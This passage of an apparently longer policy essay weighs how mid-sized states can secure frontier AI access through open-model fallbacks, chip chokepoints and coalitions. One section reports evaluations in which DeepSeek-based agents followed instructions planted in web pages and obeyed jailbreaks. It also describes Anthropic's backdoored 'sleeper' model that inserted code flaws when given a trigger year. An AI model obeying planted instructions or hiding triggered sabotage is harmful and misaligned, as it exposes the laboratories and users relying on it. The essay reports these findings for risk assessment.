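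A state also needs chips to run the open model as a fallback. If it has only enough to move half of its work, the fallback is worth 40 instead of 80, and the equal-split price rises from 10 to 30. Spare chips can therefore save a government money in negotiations even if it never switches.

### The case for leverage

The example has only one supplier. If two companies offer equally good frontier models, they undercut each other to win the state's business, and the price falls towards the cost of supply even if the open model is poor. Something like this happened in spring 2026, after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon gave a limited group access to a rival cyber model and decided to include the European Commission. Anthropic then offered the EU access to Mythos after talks. AISI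 had already received Mythos and published an evaluation of it in April. Britain's skill at testing models, which is useful to developers, probably helped it get early access.

All the leading closed developers are American, and the order of June 2026 showed that Washington can stop a company from serving customers it wants to serve. If Washington restricted all of these developers at once, competition among them would no longer protect their customers. A Chinese open model is the main competitor outside Washington's control, so it helps a state more in a dispute with the US government than in a price negotiation with Anthropic. Reiners (2026) argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the EU benefits from Chinese competition with the closed American laboratories.

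The US government can weaken this competition indirectly. Reiners reports that in November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese AI companies from using data centres abroad. If that slows Moonshot and Zhipu AI, their models will be less useful as a fallback, and countries that had no part in the decision will have to pay more for access to American models.

Forethought gives another reason for optimism, which is that AI needs factories, workers, expertise, supplier relationships and trusted brands before it can produce much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. Developers of general-purpose technologies also often keep only a small share of the benefits, especially when they compete on price. If both points hold for AI, most of the gains will arise outside the United States, and a good part of them will stay in those countries. Forethought's default forecast is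 less favorable, with the United States possibly producing 99% of the world's output. The optimistic outcome also depends on AI not making it easy to build the missing factories in the United States.

Forethought suggests several ways to secure access. A government could help an AI company build data centres on its territory in return for guaranteed use of the best models, which would also give the company more bargaining power against Washington. It could buy shares in the company on the same condition. Or its economy could use frontier AI so heavily that the companies would lose a lot of revenue by cutting it off.

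Heavy use makes the customer more dependent too. Suppose a country reorganises its hospitals and factories around frontier AI. The value of access rises from 100 to 200, but the value of the open fallback rises only from 80 to 120, because the new systems rely on abilities that the open models lack. If the country and the provider split the gain over the fallback equally, the country pays 40 instead of 10 and keeps 160 instead of 90. The country is right to adopt the technology, but it would now lose much more from a sudden cut-off.

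### The case for dependence

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three ways a foreign AI supplier can let a country down. It can behave like an ordinary software vendor and slowly raise prices or withhold the full version. It can restrict supply, as the oil exporters' group OPEC does, perhaps because it wants scarce chips for its own training runs or for customers at home. Or it can cut the country off altogether, as Russia has done with gas.

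An open model protects well against rising prices, because a customer whose software works with several models can switch to it. It protects less well when chips are scarce, because a shortage raises the cost of renting computing power for every model. The state therefore needs chips of its own. After a complete cut-off, the state can keep essential work going with an open model, but that model falls further behind newer ones every month.

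Leicht doubts that open models can ever be a dependable source of frontier AI. He wrote in early 2026 that they were usually a generation behind, and he asked whether China would keep releasing them once other countries depended on them. The gap had narrowed to about three months by the end of the year, but his question about future releases is still a good one, especially now that Beijing has drafted export rules for AI. He also says nobody can stockpile AI capability. That is true of frontier capability, but a ministry can store a model on a hard drive if it accepts being a few months behind.

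He proposes that governments sign framework agreements with several American developers and cloud companies. The agreements would cover governments' own use and set basic terms for private companies, which now sign up individually for services that developers can change at will. Allies would also keep a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback.

A state that replaces an American service with a Chinese open model can run the version it has without either government's permission. But it relies on a Chinese company for the next version and usually on an American one for chips. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that both the American and Chinese options could come under US jurisdiction if Washington starts deciding which Chinese models its companies and allies may run.

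They find some encouragement in a letter that the Little Tech Association sent to the US government on 22 July for 179 founders and member companies. The association accepts tighter rules for models that a company in a hostile country controls or operates remotely, but argues that the same rules shouldn't apply when a domestic company runs or adapts publicly available weights. If Washington adopts this distinction, allies will probably be able to keep running the Chinese models they have downloaded.

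### Behaviour built into the weights

A Chinese model that runs on a ministry's own machines doesn't send data to Beijing, but it keeps the behaviour its developer trained into it. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation in which three DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models used for comparison. This matters for a chatbot in schools or a system that summarises the news, but much less for an agent that debugs training code.

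CAISI's security results are more relevant to research, because a research agent constantly reads other people's code and papers. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. An attacker could use this weakness to steal a laboratory's passwords or corrupt its experiments. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

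CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so it has a stake in how Chinese models compare. The results are also more than a year old and don't show how Kimi K3.1 Pro would do. But the joint test with AISI in July 2026 found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Moonshot warns the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits.

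A hidden trigger would be harder to find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still be unsafe, though it isn't evidence that any Chinese developer has done this.

Open weights at least let users address these problems. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship had suppressed. A laboratory can also give an agent few passwords, keep it on a separate network and log its actions, to limit the damage if it is hijacked. These measures all require skilled people, so using a free model safely can still be expensive.

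### When a chokepoint helps

A chokepoint can give a state bargaining power by making a failed negotiation more expensive for the other side. Suppose the state whose open fallback is worth 80 can threaten to withhold something whose loss would cost the United States 20. If withholding it cost the state nothing, the equal-split price would fall from 10 to zero. But the state would lose sales and face retaliation. If that cost it 10, the price would be 5. If it cost 30, the price would be 15, and the state would have been better off making no threat.

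In general, the price is (frontier premium + the state's own cost − the other side's cost) ÷ 2, which in the last case is (20 + 30 − 20) ÷ 2 = 15. A threat therefore lowers the price only if it would hurt the other side more than the state. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* lists this as one of three conditions for real leverage. The other two are that the leading power lacks an easy substitute and that the state can withstand escalation for long enough.

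The table compares the four assets that come up most often. The timings are rough, because nobody has tried most of these threats.

| Asset | Who decides | When withholding it would bite | What retaliation could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | The Dutch government | Servicing: weeks or months. New machines: a year or more | ASML's American parts and customers |
| Korean memory chips | The South Korean government and two companies | When buyers' stocks run out, probably within months | Military protection, car exports, supplies of AI chips |
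| Gulf power and capital | A few ruling families | Power: at once. Capital: at the next funding round | Chip licences, military protection |
| European industrial data | Thousands of companies | Over several years | Access to American models and cloud services |

#### Lithography

ASML should be the best example of a chokepoint, since it is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used to print the most advanced chips. Dylan, a former policy lead at AISI, tested this by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about talks between 2022 and 2024. In these talks, the US government wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China older but still valuable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

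The Dutch seem to have won less from the Americans than the timing of their controls suggests. The Dutch and American governments reached a deal in January 2023, but the Dutch controls came only in June, and ASML had licences to keep shipping until January 2024. It sent China 21 of the machines in October 2023 alone. But the former officials told Dylan that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences early after the Americans complained about the number of shipments.

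Washington could have acted alone through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. One official called it a "pistol on the table". Several said they had held back out of respect for the alliance, and none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. These are the recollections of a small group, but the Netherlands had as strong a position in the supply chain as any middle power is likely to get.

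ASML gives Europe limited leverage, mostly because the company itself depends on other countries. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) notes that less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue came from Europe and that its largest customer is TSMC in Taiwan. If the Netherlands withheld new machines, Taiwanese factories would suffer first, and American AI companies only later. Stopping repairs would work faster, because ASML's engineers work alongside the machines and have skills that customers can't easily replace.

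guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, adds that ASML sells only about 40 EUV machines a year (Dylan says about 70) to a handful of countries and needs to work closely with its customers to stay ahead. Losing even one market would damage the business that makes the Netherlands important. guywj compares a chokepoint to a bee sting, because using it gives everyone else a reason to develop a substitute.

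In November 2026, the United States was again making threats. Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they refused, Casteels explains, Washington would extend its controls to any machine with even one American component. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales.

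The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over a US bill to curb ASML's sales (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Lawmakers hoped to attach it to the defence bill that Congress was due to take up in December. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article relaying a Reuters report, says the Dutch would first ask Washington not to enforce the law and would then consider countermeasures with the EU. Countermeasures would go further than lobbying, but their aim would be to protect ASML's sales, not to win access to AI models.

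The Netherlands could also face retaliation from China if it complied. Reiners points out that European companies suffered when Beijing restricted rare earths in 2025 during a dispute with Washington. He thinks Beijing might punish the Dutch to discourage others from siding with the United States.

The Netherlands makes these decisions alone, because export controls are a national responsibility in the EU. Encompass' *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* recommends moving them to the EU level, which would spread any retaliation across 27 countries and make it harder to pressure any one of them. The Dutch may not want this, because it would give the other 26 countries a say over the most valuable company in Europe.

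The MATCH Act could also affect the supply of open models. If Chinese factories lose ASML's engineers, they will produce fewer chips, and Chinese developers will find it harder to stay close to the frontier. A chip shortage also gives those developers a reason to publish their weights, so they might release as many open models as before, but weaker ones.

#### Memory, energy and data

Withholding South Korean memory might put pressure on buyers faster than withholding lithography machines. A chip factory can keep printing with the machines it already has, but every new AI chip needs its own high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. The American company Micron makes nearly all of the rest and couldn't quickly replace them. A halt in South Korean supply would therefore be hard to work around once buyers had used up their stocks.

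Halting memory exports would also be very costly for South Korea, which would lose sales during a boom and risk American tariffs. The country relies on American troops for protection against North Korea, so it is badly placed to withstand escalation. Its planned frontier project needs 10,000 of Nvidia's new chips, which are likely to contain South Korean memory, so a halt could delay its own AI programme.

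The Gulf states' bargaining power depends on timing. Before construction, an American company can build its data centre elsewhere. Once it has spent billions of dollars on a site that it can't move, the host can ask for more, such as guaranteed use of the models that run there. The UAE could also cut off a data centre's electricity immediately. But the first buildings in Abu Dhabi were only entering commissioning in December. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the host soon needs new American licences to replace them. Withholding Gulf capital would take longer to have an effect, because a fund can refuse only future investments, and AI companies have other investors.

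Industrial data is the hardest of the four assets for a government to withhold, because it belongs to thousands of companies with their own interests. American chatbots work well without records from German machine tools, but over several years a lack of such data could hold back models that design products or run factories.

A company that hands over its data can't take it back, so it can trade the same records only once. Brookings recommends federated training, in which each company trains a shared model on its own premises and shares only the changes to the model. The raw data never leaves the plant, and the company keeps something to bargain with next time. China, where 54% of the world's new industrial robots were installed in 2024, has plenty of industrial data of its own. American developers may therefore need data from Europe and Japan more if they want to compete with Chinese factories.

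### Leicht's trade and Caffarra's objection

Leicht has argued since early 2025 that middle powers should trade assets like these for secure access. He reasons that as intelligence becomes cheap, the things AI still needs become more valuable. Suppose AI triples factory output, and the United States has 100 units of industrial capacity while an ally has 50. The United States would produce 300 units alone and 450 with the ally. To reach 450 alone, it would need AI that multiplied output by 4.5. In a close race with China, Washington should be willing to offer models, chips and military protection in exchange for that help. Leicht advises countries to negotiate early, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

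In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that shared values and strategic logic have failed to keep alliances stable. He would base them on hard leverage and mutual dependence, which last as long as allies produce something America wants. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the best outcome as integration across the whole alliance, with each country doing what it is good at.

In a later essay, Leicht proposes closer ties between American laboratories and European manufacturers. The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this would make Europe's position worse. As she describes the plan in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the Americans would supply the models, the Europeans would supply the data and expertise, and governments would encourage joint ventures, so that each side would need the other too much to exploit it.

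Caffarra doesn't believe in that balance. She asks who would own the computing power and who would keep the profits once a factory had come to depend on a model. In her view, Europe has lost this contest once before, in cloud computing, and Leicht's plan is "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She wants Europe to build its own stack, from computing power upwards. She also rejects the term "middle power" for Europe because she thinks it casts Europe as a supplicant.

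Much of the disagreement is about which partner could leave more easily. If a German manufacturer spent two years connecting its plants to an American model and would need another two to switch, the developer could raise the price by almost the full cost of switching and use what it had learned to serve a Korean competitor. The manufacturer would have contributed valuable data and ended up with less bargaining power. But if the plants could move to another model in a week with little loss of output, the developer would have to keep its prices reasonable.

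A government can test this before it subsidises a joint venture by asking the manufacturer to run part of a plant on a different model for a day. Leicht also wants countries to own the software that connects models to their systems, so that they can switch models. This safeguard makes his plan much stronger, but it only works if there is another good model to switch to. Caffarra's objection is right for any deal without this safeguard.

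The European stack she proposes would still need American chips for years, and Leicht warns that governments tend to protect national champions by pushing companies and officials to use weaker products. He thinks such projects are dangerous because they fail slowly, while ministers tell themselves that the problem is under control. Running open models on European computing power would be a cheaper way to start. It would give Europe some of the control that Caffarra wants, and manufacturers could switch to those models if an American partner raised its prices.

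### Pax Silica and acting together

The supply-chain group Pax Silica is the main forum for the kind of trades Leicht has in mind. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June 2026 after initial opposition from France. Brookings expects the group to help members resist Chinese pressure over minerals and chips. But Washington leads the group and uses it to compete with China.

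The State Department's draft letter opposes "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so Brookings asks whether members could build any independent capacity together.

A smaller group has since gone further. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the United States and nine partners agreed in November to do more against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Neither Saudi Arabia nor any EU country signed.

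Brookings recommends that middle powers work inside Pax Silica on minerals and chip supplies, and alongside it on models, data, cloud services and public procurement. Members of a middle-power group would buy and store advanced chips together and make sure they could move their work between cloud providers. They would point out how much the United States depends on them without threatening to withhold anything.

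After the June cut-off, Judith Dada proposed in The Economist that a coalition use that dependence more openly, as guywj describes in *The Future's Not Set*. The coalition would pool Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise, and use them to negotiate access to American models. Each asset is fragile alone, but together they might let the group withstand American escalation.

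The earlier calculation shows how pooling could help. Suppose that carrying out a threat costs a country 10 in lost sales and 20 in American retaliation, and costs the United States 20. The country loses 30 to inflict 20. If four such countries act together, and Washington can retaliate only as much in total as it would against one, each suffers 5 in retaliation instead of 20. Each country then loses 15 in total, less than the 20 it inflicts, so the threat becomes worth making. The gain disappears if Washington can punish each of the four as severely as it would punish one alone.

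A coalition's bargaining power also disappears if members leave. After the June cut-off, Leicht warned that losing any member would further destabilise an already fragile coalition, and Washington could offer one country a better deal to break it up. There is little sign of Dada's coalition so far. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration while the Dutch were fighting the MATCH Act. The closest thing to joint action is the Dutch effort to oppose that bill with Germany, France and the European Commission.

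### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection, so that a state doesn't have to bet on open models, American goodwill or a coalition. Operators of essential services would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one under American and one under Chinese jurisdiction, plus an open model. They would store the open model's weights in their own country, with enough chips to run it, and regularly practise switching over.

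That advice needs some care for sensitive work, because a service run by a Chinese company has risks that downloaded weights don't. The UAE's promise to limit its AI ties with China may also rule out a Chinese supplier. For countries in that position, the best combination may be a second American supplier and a stored open model. This would protect them against decisions by a company, but only partly against decisions by the US government.

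The diplomatic layer is a set of promises from the governments that control frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation if access stops. They compare these terms to agreements on energy supplies. Promises can't stop a determined government from restricting access, but they would have helped in June, when Washington had published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. A state with a working alternative is more likely to get such terms because it can refuse a bad offer.

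Countries would share computing power regionally where they couldn't afford it alone, train people to test and run models, and maintain basic cyber security. Woodward and Rogoyski say a poor country should put security basics ahead of training models, since most successful attacks still exploit old software and weak passwords.

They roughly estimate that a state might spend $200 million on chips and buildings to run models, $25 million on adapting five models to its languages and needs, and $40 million a year on testing and training staff. Over five years that comes to $425 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of Leicht's $500 billion project. The United States takes similar precautions. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to use models from a range of suppliers and to keep control of the systems they run on.

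Britain already has most of these layers. It has public supercomputers, AISI to test models, and a group of companies building an open national model due in late 2026. The June withdrawal still affected British users along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because Britain can't buy guaranteed access to American models on its own.

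These measures would protect a hospital or a tax office better than a research laboratory. A hospital that switched to its stored model might hardly notice the difference for a few months, but a laboratory's research would be slower until access returned.
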